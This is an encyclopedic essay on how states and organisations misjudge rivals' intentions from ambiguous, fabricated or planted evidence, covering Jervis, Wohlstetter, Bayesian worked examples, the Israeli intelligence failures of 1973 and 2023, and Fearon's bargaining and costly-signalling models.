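# Misjudging a rival's intentions from unreliable or planted evidence

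## What it means to misjudge a rival

Governments, armies and companies have to judge what their rivals plan to do, and they often get it wrong. They can't see the plans themselves, so they infer a rival's intentions from informants' reports, public statements and visible actions such as troop movements, purchases and building work. Much of this evidence is ambiguous, and some of it is false, including some that the rival planted for them to find. The subject developed around war and espionage, but governments and AI companies now face the same problem when they decide how fast to move based on what they believe their competitors are building.

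### Intention and capability

An intention is what an actor plans to do in given circumstances, while a capability is what it is able to do. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, a short paper on how states misread each other, the political scientist Jervis (1968) loosely defined a state's intentions as the ways it "feels it will act in a wide range of future contingencies". These are rarely detailed plans, and Jervis added that leaders may not themselves know what they would do when the moment came. An observer looking for a rival's secret plan may therefore be looking for one that does not yet exist.

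Capabilities are usually easier to observe than intentions, since ships and factories take years to build and are hard to hide. But one capability can serve several intentions, so a missile force meant to deter an attack can look much like a force meant to launch one. Preparing for the worst the rival could do, without trying to judge its intentions, is expensive, and the rival will see the preparations and have to interpret them in turn.

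An attacker can mislead its victim about the time, place, strength or style of an attack, or about whether it means to attack at all. In *Deception*, a 1972 talk to American military planners, Davis and Grabo, officials at the US government's warning centre, argued that this last kind of deception leads to the worst disasters, because a victim who expects no attack makes no preparations. Their examples were Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Chinese offensive in Korea in November 1950.

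An observer can misjudge a rival by failing to see a hostile plan or programme that exists (a missed threat) or by seeing one that does not (a false alarm). The observer can always make fewer errors of one kind by accepting more of the other. An intelligence service that reports every suspicious movement will miss little, but it will raise many false alarms and people will stop listening to it.

### Signals and noise

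A signal is a statement or action from which an observer draws conclusions about a rival's intentions. Noise is the irrelevant or misleading information that surrounds the true signals. The American strategist Roberta Wohlstetter brought these terms to the study of surprise attack in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which examines why the United States failed to foresee the Japanese attack on its fleet in Hawaii. According to the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, she found that the country had never before had such complete intelligence on an enemy. But no person or agency held all the signals at once, and none of the last-minute estimates listed Pearl Harbor among the likely targets. In Washington, the signals competed with a mass of traffic about the war in Europe, and three earlier alerts in 1941 had come to nothing. Wohlstetter blamed "a plethora of irrelevant" materials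 rather than a lack of relevant ones. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and her husband Albert, quotes her point that the famous warnings look unequivocal only in hindsight, because in December 1941 there was also good evidence for all the wrong readings. Japan itself did not make its final decision to attack until the last minute. She concluded that no source, including codebreaking, will provide certainty and that plans have to work without it. The CIA reviewer, L. B. Kirkpatrick, thought this too gloomy, because the United States had since built the central analysis that it lacked in 1941. The attacks of 11 September 2001 took place under that improved system, and the commission that investigated them cited her book prominently.

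### Ambiguous, fabricated and planted evidence

Noise is a broad word, and it covers bad evidence with quite different causes.

Ambiguous evidence is genuine but fits more than one explanation. Jervis compared it to looking at a ball with one eye shut. A nearby golf ball, a baseball further off and a basketball further still can all cast the same image on the retina, and without other clues the viewer can't tell which it is, however long they look. He thought such cases were rare in vision but common in international politics. Someone who guesses wrong from ambiguous evidence has not necessarily reasoned badly.

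Fabricated evidence comes from a source who invents it for his own ends, usually money, asylum or importance. He does not particularly care what the observer believes about the rival, as long as the observer keeps rewarding him. He therefore tends to invent material about whatever the observer asks.

A planted signal is false evidence that a rival places for an observer to find. A controlled source is an informant who appears to serve the observer but reports what the rival dictates. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) examines a real controlled source, Aleksandr Zhomov. The KGB, the Soviet security service, sent him to the CIA in the 1980s as a false volunteer. He was part of a disinformation campaign to protect Aldrich Ames, the KGB's agent inside the CIA.

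Planted evidence works best when it comes through a channel with a good record. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union announced military exercises in Eastern Europe as cover for the troop movements that preceded its invasion of Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts believed the announcements. Davis and Grabo thought this was because Moscow had announced such exercises for years, and every one had taken place. Some reviews written after the invasion still described the 1968 exercises as if they had happened. The two officials concluded from this, and from the Soviet denials about missiles in Cuba in 1962, that a government that always lied would deceive nobody, so one that wants to deceive on an important matter has to tell the truth about most minor ones.

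The introduction to their talk summarises a study by the deception scholar Barton Whaley of 168 battles fought between 1914 and 1968. Deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82% of the cases of strategic surprise. Most battles happen in wars that both sides already know they are fighting, so this figure is better evidence about hiding the time and place of an attack than about hiding an intention to attack at all.

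An observer should respond differently to ordinary noise than to planted evidence. Collecting more information and sorting it better should help with noise, but if the rival controls the channel, collecting more from it gives the rival more chances to plant evidence.

### What a report is worth

Probability theory provides a standard for how far a piece of evidence ought to move anyone. A review of the 2017 edition of Jervis's book on misperception, on the Australian Army's professional website The Cove, describes the Bayesian method as the optimal way to combine new information with prior beliefs. It needs two quantities. The prior is the probability that an observer gives a claim before the new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, multiplies them:

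odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way to write a probability. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, however alarming it sounds.

In this example with invented numbers, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival runs a secret weapons programme. An informant then reports that the programme exists. An honest informant would make such a report with probability 0.8 if there is a programme and, by mistake, with probability 0.1 if there is none. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so the odds go from 0.25 to 2 and the estimate rises from 20% to 67%.

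Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival controls the informant and would have him report a programme in any case. The observer has to average over both possibilities:

- If the programme exists, the probability of the report is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86.
- If it does not exist, the probability of the report is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37.

The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 2.3, so the same report raises the estimate only to 37%. The ratio falls almost entirely because the chance of hearing about a programme that does not exist has nearly quadrupled.

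The same informant then sends a second report. An observer who treats the two reports as honest and independent multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 8 twice, gets odds of 16 to 1, and is 94% sure. An observer who allows a 30% chance that both reports are controlled divides 0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 = 0.748 by 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 = 0.307, which gives a ratio of 2.4 and an estimate of 38%. The second report raises the trusting observer's estimate by 27 percentage points and the wary observer's by about one.

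| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Estimate that the programme exists |
|---|---|---|
| No report | – | 20% |
| One report, source certainly honest | 8 | 67% |
| One report, 30% chance of control | 2.3 | 37% |
| Two reports, same source, certainly honest | 64 | 94% |
| Two reports, same source, 30% chance of control | 2.4 | 38% |
| Two reports, separate sources, each with its own 30% chance of control | 5.4 | 57% |

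Repeated reports through a compromised channel add almost nothing. A third report from the same informant would lower the estimate to 35%, because an honest informant would fail to report a real programme one time in five, while a controlled informant with orders to report it never fails. An unbroken run of reports is therefore evidence of control. The probability that the rival controls this informant rises from 30% to 64% after one report and to 76% after two. A separate channel does help, as the last line of the table shows, provided that it really is separate.

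These results depend a good deal on the 30% suspicion that the informant is under control. Begoum, in *Observations on the Double Agent*, a CIA article on running such agents, calls these operations among the most demanding in counterintelligence and warns off any service without both competence and sophistication. That difficulty is a reason to think that most informants are not under control. But even with the suspicion cut to 5%, one report yields 58% instead of 67%, two yield 73% instead of 94%, and a third adds nothing. The observer's opinion of the source limits how much confidence any number of its reports can justify, and usually nobody can tell the observer how much suspicion is right.

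The example also assumes that the rival would want the observer to believe in a programme. A rival that has one and wants to hide it would keep its informant quiet. Silence from an honest informant should lower the estimate from 20% to 5%. If there is a 30% chance that the rival is keeping him silent, the estimate should fall only to 11%. Silence can also be a reason to raise an estimate. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) applied a Bayesian model to Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread.

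Whether to act also depends on the harm each error would do. On a simple reckoning, an observer should respond when the probability of the threat, times the harm from missing it, exceeds the probability that there is no threat, times the harm from a false alarm. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and only the observer who trusts the informant responds to the first report. If a missed threat is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10%, and a response was warranted before any report came in. Blum and Paté-Cornell argue similarly that in 1941 the probability of any particular attack was fairly low, but the consequences were grave enough that the calculation would have been worth showing to the people in charge. The analyst in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* can also wait to learn more, which is sensible only if the next piece of evidence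 will come from a better source than the last.

### Three explanations and what they leave open

One explanation for why observers misjudge their rivals is that observers' existing beliefs shape what they notice and how they read it, as Jervis argued. Another is that rivals have incentives to mislead, so their statements are weak evidence and only actions that a deceptive rival would be unlikely to take are worth much as evidence. A third concerns the organisations that collect the evidence, pass it on and decide who sees it.

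Wohlstetter's material on Pearl Harbor includes evidence for each of them. Officials attended to the signals that fitted what they already expected. Japan ran an elaborate deception programme. The decoded Japanese messages known as MAGIC went to a handful of people, who saw them briefly and each assumed that the others had read them the same way. In the worked example, beliefs supply the prior and influence the estimate of the likelihood ratio, while a rival's incentives determine the correct ratio. Organisations affect whether anyone can calculate it. An office that removes the informant's name from a report before passing it on can easily make one source look like two, which raises the estimate from 38% to 57%.

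The explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different remedies. Training analysts to doubt their assumptions offers little protection against a well-run controlled source, and catching the source changes little if leaders had already made up their minds. Scholars also disagree about how much planted evidence can achieve by itself, including whether false American reports helped push the Soviet Union further into germ weapons. Newer disputes concern whether AI makes rivals easier or harder to read, and whether Washington and Beijing, or the leading AI companies, are racing against plans their competitors do not have. An accurate picture might not slow such a race, since a rival may be as ambitious as feared. A rival that is holding back must still prove it to people who have good reason to suspect a trick.

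## The view that existing beliefs cause the error

In his 1968 paper, Jervis set out fourteen hypotheses about how leaders misjudge rivals. The first is that leaders tend to fit new evidence to the theory they already hold. He drew on psychology experiments and diplomatic history, and developed the argument in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

### How expectations shape what leaders see

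In an experiment that Jervis relied on, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people a set of playing cards, some of them in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once they had identified one, they spotted others much faster. Jervis thought that leaders behave similarly, and that an existing belief has the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous and the leader is confident. A leader can dismiss contradictory reports that arrive one at a time, because each is a small problem, but the same reports arriving together might make the leader reconsider.

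Much of what leaders expect comes from experience. For at least ten years after Prussia's war with France in 1870–71, most European statesmen thought that Bismarck, the German chancellor, had aggressive plans, when he mainly wanted to preserve the new status quo. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like his earlier ones to prepare for war. Training also shapes expectations. In another experiment, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Jervis pointed out that nobody could say which group saw the pictures accurately. He suggested that professional diplomats, who are trained to watch for aggressors, rarely miss one but often suspect states content with the status quo.

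Leaders also tend to see a rival as more unified and deliberate than it is. They see its finished policy but not the quarrels and disobedience behind it. Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, study notes on the 1976 book, quotes the book's remark that "like confusion, stupidity is rarely given its due". When Germany and the United States tried to settle a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s, agents of both countries behaved provocatively on the islands. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy.

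Policymakers also overrate their own part in a rival's actions. When a rival does what they want, they credit their own influence, as American representatives did when the new Bolshevik government changed course after their protests. When it does something harmful, they tend to think it meant to harm them all along, and they overlook the possibility that it is reacting to them out of fear. They know they mean no harm and assume the rival knows it too. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* describes how this can backfire. In 1907–08 President Theodore Roosevelt played up American tension with Japan, expecting Britain to restrain the Japanese, but British officials concluded that it was Washington that needed a warning.

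### Rational and irrational consistency

Fitting evidence to a belief is not always a mistake. Jervis called it irrational only when people act under pressures that they would not accept as legitimate if they were aware of them. He argued that someone with good grounds for thinking the Soviet Union hostile should be suspicious of what it likes. Some psychologists during the Cold War had instead seen an emotional reflex in the way Westerners distrusted any proposal that Moscow praised. The suspicion Jervis defended is an example of rational consistency, in which beliefs agree because the things they are about are really connected.

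Irrational consistency is agreement between beliefs that have little logical connection. In the winter of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a military base from Finland. Finns who thought giving way would be disastrous also thought the Soviets would back down if Finland stood firm, while those who thought the concession would do little harm expected the Soviets to fight. How much harm the concession would do is a separate question from whether the Soviets would go to war over it. Holding both beliefs spared each group a painful choice. Jervis thought the Finns who favoured concessions were probably right on both points, so beliefs that fit together suspiciously well can still be true.

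Two observers can read one fact in opposite ways without either being irrational. In a hypothetical case, two analysts each think there is a 50% chance that a rival plans to attack, and the rival then announces a cut in its army. One analyst thinks that a state planning an attack would announce such a cut with probability 0.1, and a peaceful state with probability 0.4. Her estimate of the chance of an attack falls to 20%. The other thinks that this rival likes to lull its victims, so he puts the probabilities at 0.4 for an attacker and 0.2 for a peaceful state. His estimate rises to 67%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and they disagree because they have different beliefs about how the rival operates.

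Two analysts can reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose both accept that a report is three times as likely to appear if the rival plans to attack as if it does not. An analyst who first put the chance of a planned attack at 10% would raise it to 25%, and one who started at 60% would raise it to 82%.

Bias is hard to prove from a single judgment. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) cites American secretary of state John Foster Dulles's view of Soviet arms cuts in the 1950s as an example of seeing threats in partly cooperative acts. Dulles may have been biased, but to show it, a critic would have to examine his reasons for distrusting Moscow as well as his conclusion.

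### Spirals and deterrence

The belief about a rival that matters most is often whether it is frightened or ambitious. In the spiral model, two states that could settle their differences each see the other's defensive measures as preparations for attack. Each responds by arming or threatening, which confirms the other's fears. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand. It takes restraint or concessions as weakness, demands more, and may later dismiss a serious warning because earlier ones were not carried out.

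| | The rival is mainly afraid | The rival wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
| **Threaten or arm** | Its fear grows and it arms in turn | It may hold back |
| **Concede or hold back** | Tension may fall | It demands more and doubts later threats |

The right policy for one kind of rival makes the other kind more dangerous, and the result can look like proof that the policy was right. A government that threatens a frightened rival meets more hostility, decides that its threats were too mild and makes stronger ones. In the 1970s Richard Perle, later a senior Pentagon official, argued that a United States in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up its arms, since being wrong would only waste money. His argument leaves out the Soviet reaction to the buildup. In 1950 China intervened in Korea as American troops advanced towards its border. The secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had seen no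 danger of this because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout, gives conditions for choosing between firmness and concession. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state is testing whether others have noticed. Conceding to a claim that both sides regard as legitimate is less likely to invite further demands. Concession is riskier when the rival is strong, because it will probably credit its own threats for the gain, or when the concession would help it take more. Most of these conditions depend on the rival's aims and how it sees itself, which the observer is unsure about.

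Rising hostility doesn't prove that two states have misjudged each other, because it can also come from a real conflict of aims. The United States and Japan grew steadily more hostile in the 1930s, but Jervis did not think this was a spiral. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance. Even long after the event, experts can find it hard to tell a spiral from a real conflict. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls being surprised to realise Jervis had argued that the Cold War was not caused by a security dilemma, in which one state's search for safety makes others less safe. Jervis wrote in *Psychology and Security* that he had given different answers over the years about whether it was.

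He advised choosing policies that will not fail disastrously if the judgment behind them is wrong, by combining a visible willingness to fight with credible reassurance. He admitted that neither scholars nor governments had fully worked out how to do this. The 1976 book, as Domsalla quotes it, also urges people in a policy debate to ask what the rival could do that would count as evidence against their own view.

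Jervis thought states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threatening acts attract more attention than cooperative ones. Before the 1973 war, Israel believed that Egypt feared an attack, which Jervis cited as a rare case of leaders seeing fear in a rival.

### Israel in October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Israeli military intelligence had rated war as unlikely until that morning. The Agranat Commission, the Israeli state inquiry into the failure, put much of the blame on a belief that Israelis came to call the Concept. According to the Concept, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and offset the Israeli air force, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

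The Concept was reasonable when analysts adopted it. It rested on good evidence from inside Egypt, including material from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late president Nasser who had access to President Sadat's office and spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. But in October 1972 Sadat told his commanders that he would fight with the weapons he had. He wanted a limited war to win a foothold across the canal and restart diplomacy, which did not require defeating the Israeli air force. Analysts continued to rely on the Concept after this change in Egyptian policy.

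In the spring of 1973 Israel received warnings of an Egyptian attack. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. The army made expensive preparations anyway, and no attack came. This strengthened Zeira's position the next time the question arose.

By early October, Egyptian troops had massed along the canal. Egypt announced an exercise, which was easy to believe because it had often held exercises and called up its reservists. Analysts attributed the Syrian build-up partly to fear of Israel, whose pilots had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft on 13 September. On the night of 4 October the Soviet Union began to fly its advisers' families out of both countries, which was much harder to reconcile with an exercise. In a summary the next day, intelligence analysts listed the signs of an offensive in detail but still concluded that the probability of war was low. They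 based this on knowing of no change in Egypt's own assessment of the military balance, so they were using the belief in question to dismiss the evidence against it.

Late on 5 October Marwan met Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, in London and told him the attack would come around sunset the next day. The message reached Israel before dawn, and the government began to mobilise that morning. The attack started at 2 p.m. Israel had about ten hours' warning, but its plans for calling up the reserves assumed at least 48. Zeira later claimed that Marwan had been working for Egypt, but the Mossad rejected this.

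Beliefs do not explain the whole failure. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote at the start of October that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the assessment on.

### Israel in October 2023

Fifty years and a day after that attack, Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The Israeli army published the main findings of its own inquiries in February 2025. It concluded that it had long believed Hamas was deterred and more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting a major war. Officers had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault more than a year before the attack and judged it beyond the group's abilities. At worst, planners expected a ground raid from up to eight points on the border, but Hamas used more than 60 routes. Hours before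 the attack, the army noticed signs such as fighters switching their phones to the Israeli network, but commanders held back from acting on them because they believed Hamas did not want war.

In 1973 Israel knew broadly what forces Egypt had but misjudged what Sadat would do with them. In 2023 the Israeli army misjudged both Hamas's intentions and its capabilities, and each mistake made the other harder to notice. Officers who believed that Hamas did not want a war had little reason to take its war plan seriously, and because the plan looked unrealistic, they had little reason to doubt that Hamas was deterred. Whether Hamas wanted to attack and whether it could are largely separate questions, and Jervis thought people should be suspicious when their beliefs about separate questions all support the same conclusion. Israel also had no informant as well placed as Marwan who warned it in time.

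The inquiries are useful but not independent, because the army was investigating itself. It did not examine the decisions of political leaders, and a panel of retired senior officers later judged several of the inquiries inadequate. An organisation may also be more comfortable blaming a mistaken belief that everyone shared than negligence by particular people.

### Hindsight and Jervis's reply

The main objection to blaming beliefs is that people have to rely on them, and relying on them looks foolish only when it leads to a mistake. Zeira's analysts had relied on the same belief in the spring of 1973 and had been right.

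Jervis accepted much of this objection and supplied some of the best examples for it. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had shifted against its neighbours, which stars should not do. The object was Neptune, but he crossed out one observation, put a question mark beside the other and missed the discovery. Yet an astronomer who reconsidered accepted theory after every odd reading would make no progress. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler, but like Neville Chamberlain he fitted each Nazi action to what he already believed. Jervis wrote that when a decision is made, the view that later proves wrong may have as much evidence behind it as the correct one, or more.

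Jervis replied that leaders and scholars more often err by holding on to a theory too long than by giving it up too soon, and that they overlook how well their evidence fits other theories. In April 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German warships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic, and took the ships' course as confirmation. The course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, which followed. Jervis thought they should have been less confident in their guess, though he did not think it foolish. By contrast, when Hitler occupied the Czech lands in March 1939, nobody could explain it by a wish to unite all Germans, and the appeasers changed their minds.

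That is a fairer test of the Israeli analysts than whether war came. They had some reason to discount the Egyptian exercise, since exercises had usually led to nothing. But a disguised attack would have looked the same as an exercise, so what they saw did not support the Concept either. The Soviet evacuation was evidence of an attack rather than an exercise, and the analysts should have raised their estimate of the risk more than they did. Even a low estimate did not justify waiting for certainty, because the reserves needed two days to mobilise.

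The claim that leaders usually cling to their beliefs for too long is harder to establish. Jervis acknowledged that historians and political scientists study conflict more than peaceful relations, so they know little about how accurate perceptions are when nothing goes wrong. Cases in which a leader rightly ignored an alarming report seldom become famous. A collection of disasters therefore cannot establish how often fixed beliefs mislead leaders, though it can show how such beliefs contribute to error.

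### Testing the remedy

Jervis suggested that decision-makers write down in advance what would count against their theories and have people argue for unpopular ones, preferably people who believe them. In 1962, ships with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water on their way to Cuba. Their cargo had to be bulky but light, which pointed to missiles. Jervis thought that only someone trying to show that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice this. After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. The unit still existed in October 2023, so a devil's advocate is not enough if commanders do not act on the advice.

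Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, turned similar ideas into a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, then the evidence, and marks in a grid whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits all the explanations, because it doesn't help in choosing between them, then tries to disprove the explanations and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. In the Norwegian case, an analyst using this procedure would have set aside the ships' initial course, since it fitted both a breakout and an invasion.

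Experiments have given the method little support. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked a small group of professionals, half of them with experience in intelligence analysis, to work out the cause of an explosion aboard the American battleship Iowa. Both groups gave too much weight to evidence for the explanation they favoured. The method reduced this bias only among those without that experience.

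In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested 50 intelligence analysts. One group was trained in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and used it, while the other worked without any set procedure. The analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, using statistics supplied by the researchers, so their estimates could be compared with a correct answer. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final estimates were slightly less accurate. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. In a companion paper, *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel reported that trained analysts skipped some of the steps and that the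 evidence was mixed on whether the method reduced confirmation bias.

A likely weakness of the basic method is that it counts evidence against each explanation without accounting for how probable that explanation was to begin with. An analyst who follows it closely can therefore discard a sound prior along with a bad one. The tribe experiment was also a limited test of the problem Heuer had in mind, since the analysts had no long-held theory to defend. Nor did they have reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the statistics.

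## The view that rivals' incentives to mislead cause the error

Even an unbiased observer could misjudge a rival, because the rival knows things the observer doesn't and can often gain by misrepresenting them. The standard version of this argument comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon started from the puzzle of why wars happen when both sides lose something by fighting and would do better to agree beforehand on whatever terms the war would have produced.

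### Fearon's bargaining model

In the model, two states dispute something that they can divide, such as territory, and the whole of it counts as 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side pays a cost. On average, war is worth the challenger's chance of winning minus its cost, and the same goes for the defender. Both sides therefore prefer peace to war whenever

chance that the challenger wins − challenger's cost < challenger's share < chance that the challenger wins + defender's cost

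Suppose the challenger would win with probability 0.6 and war would leave each side 0.1 worse off. War is then worth 0.5 to the challenger and 0.3 to the defender. Fighting would destroy the remaining 0.2, so any division that gives the challenger between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both.

Now suppose the defender thinks the challenger's chance of winning is only 0.4. It calculates that war is worth 0.3 to the challenger, so it may offer 0.3. The challenger expects 0.5 from a war, refuses, and they fight. An offer of 0.5 would have prevented the war, but that is the most the defender would concede, because it expects to get 0.5 from a war itself. If the two estimates of the challenger's chance differed by more than 0.2, the sum of the costs, no division would satisfy both sides. In Fearon's own example, two states divide $100, and either can start a war for all of it that costs each of them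 $20. If each is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 gives both that much.

The model assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize or compensate each other for it. Fearon thought such a division or compensation was usually possible. He also described how wars can start without misjudgment. Two states may both see a good bargain and still fight because one can't trust the other to keep it.

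Two rational governments that disagree about who would win a war should notice the disagreement and wonder what the other one knows. If they pooled their information, their estimates would converge and they would find the bargains that both prefer to fighting. Fearon concluded that ignorance alone can't cause a war between rational states, and that something must also stop them from sharing what they know.

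His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had the better information, because its spies had studied the Russian forces in the region and its leaders knew how much recent reforms had improved their own untested army. The tsar made no real concessions because he thought Japan would not dare attack. Japan might have changed his mind by explaining how it planned to win, but that would also have helped Russia prepare.

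### Cheap talk

A rival can also conceal how much it is willing to suffer. Suppose both sides agree that the challenger's chance of winning is 0.6, but the challenger doesn't know whether war would cost the defender 0.1 or 0.3. A low-cost defender would concede up to 0.7 before fighting, and a high-cost one would concede up to 0.9. The challenger is sure to get 0.7 if it demands that much. If it demands 0.9, a high-cost defender will concede it, but a low-cost one will fight, and war is worth 0.5 to the challenger. A challenger that thinks it has a 60% chance of facing the high-cost defender can expect 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 from the larger demand, so it demands 0.9 and knowingly accepts a 40% chance of war.

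Nobody in this example has reasoned badly, and whether war follows depends on which defender the challenger happens to meet. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that explaining a particular war is therefore like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

If the challenger asks the defender what war would cost it, both kinds of defender will claim a low cost. A high-cost defender keeps only 0.1 of the territory if it admits the truth, but 0.3 if the challenger believes that its cost is low. The claim is cheap talk, a statement that carries no penalty for its sender whether it is true or false. Since both kinds of defender would make it, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the challenger should ignore it. Fearon proved that in his model the challenger makes the same demand whatever the defender announces, unless the challenger chooses its demands at random. He allowed an exception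 for states that deal with each other often enough, in similar disputes, to build a reputation for honesty.

In July 1914 Germany secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 18 July the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia had reason to give it whether or not it would fight.

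Germany was also hiding its own position. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. He also pretended to go along with a British proposal for mediation. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore have seen no need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Germany and Austria to back down. If Germany wanted the war, as some historians think, a clearer warning might have made little difference.

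These incentives can favor different kinds of deception. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. It may also leave its strength unclear, as Saddam Hussein did with Iraq's weapons. An observer who knows only that a rival has reason to lie still has to work out which lie would help it.

### Signals and indices

An observer who can't rely on a rival's words will look for evidence that is harder to fake. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals from indices. He used "signal" more narrowly than Wohlstetter did, for statements and gestures whose meaning depends on a shared understanding. A diplomatic note is a signal, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is evidence that the observer trusts because it seems tied to the rival's actual intentions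 or capabilities.

An observer's theories determine what counts as an index. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo of how governments judge their adversaries, gives the example of social unrest. An official who believes that governments start wars to distract their people will see unrest in a rival state as an index of aggression, and one that the rival is unlikely to stage. A colleague who doesn't believe this will learn nothing about the rival's intentions from the same unrest.

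Once a rival discovers which indices an observer trusts, those become the most useful ones to fake. Suppose an observer checks whether a rival's soldiers are taking leave as usual. A peaceful state allows this 90% of the time, and a state about to attack allows it only 10% of the time. An observer who starts with a 50% estimate of an attack will lower it to 10% on seeing soldiers on leave. But suppose half of all attackers know about this check and imitate a peaceful state. Soldiers would then be on leave before 50% of attacks, and the estimate should fall only to 36%. An observer who doesn't know that the rival has discovered the check will still lower the estimate to 10%.

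An army that fakes this index by sending soldiers on leave is less ready to attack. The safest indices to rely on are those that a deceiver could fake only by undermining its own plan.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

A determined state faces the opposite problem, since it has to prove that it isn't bluffing. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal that might do this. A leader can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops, and he bears those costs whatever happens next. Or he can tie his hands, usually with a public commitment that voters at home would punish him for breaking, in which case he bears the cost only if a rival challenges him and he backs down.

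The table gives invented values for two defenders who look the same to the challenger. If the challenger presses its claim, the determined defender will fight and the bluffer will give way.

| Outcome | Value to a determined defender | Value to a bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the territory without a fight | 10 | 4 |
| Fights for it | 3 | −8 |
| Gives it up | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a sunk cost of 5 is certain to prevent a challenge. The determined defender incurs it and is left with 5, which is better than the 3 it would get from fighting. The bluffer would be left with −1, so it does better to give up the territory. Any sunk cost between 4 and 7 separates the two. Both would incur a smaller cost, so it would not distinguish them, and with a larger one even the determined defender would do better to fight.

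Tied hands work differently, because a bluffer pays no penalty unless he is challenged and backs down. If a commitment is sure to prevent a challenge, he will make it too. He is deterred only if he fears that the challenger will press on regardless. If he gains 4 when there is no challenge and loses 6 when he backs down, a 50% chance of a challenge gives him an expected payoff of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, and he stays silent. At 20% he can expect 2 and makes the commitment, and at 40% he breaks even.

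A penalty above 8 also makes the bluffer prefer fighting to incurring it, so his threat is no longer a bluff. This makes the threat more believable, but it also means war if the challenger doesn't believe it. Quek (2020) notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon thought tying hands carried a greater risk of war than sinking costs.

Clear examples of either kind of signal are hard to find. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviews the cases that scholars usually cite and finds almost no clear-cut sunk-cost signals. Mobilising troops is the standard example, but it also improves a state's chances in a war, so a rival may respond to the military threat rather than to the expense. On tied hands, the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Quek quotes, studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that fear of punishment at home played a crucial part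 in any of them.

### How receivers respond in experiments

Experiments can separate the effect of a signal's cost from everything else that happens in a crisis. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments, including games played for real rewards online and in a laboratory at MIT. Quek gave randomly chosen senders a stronger interest in standing firm, and they were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts. But receivers were no more likely to give way when the sender had paid.

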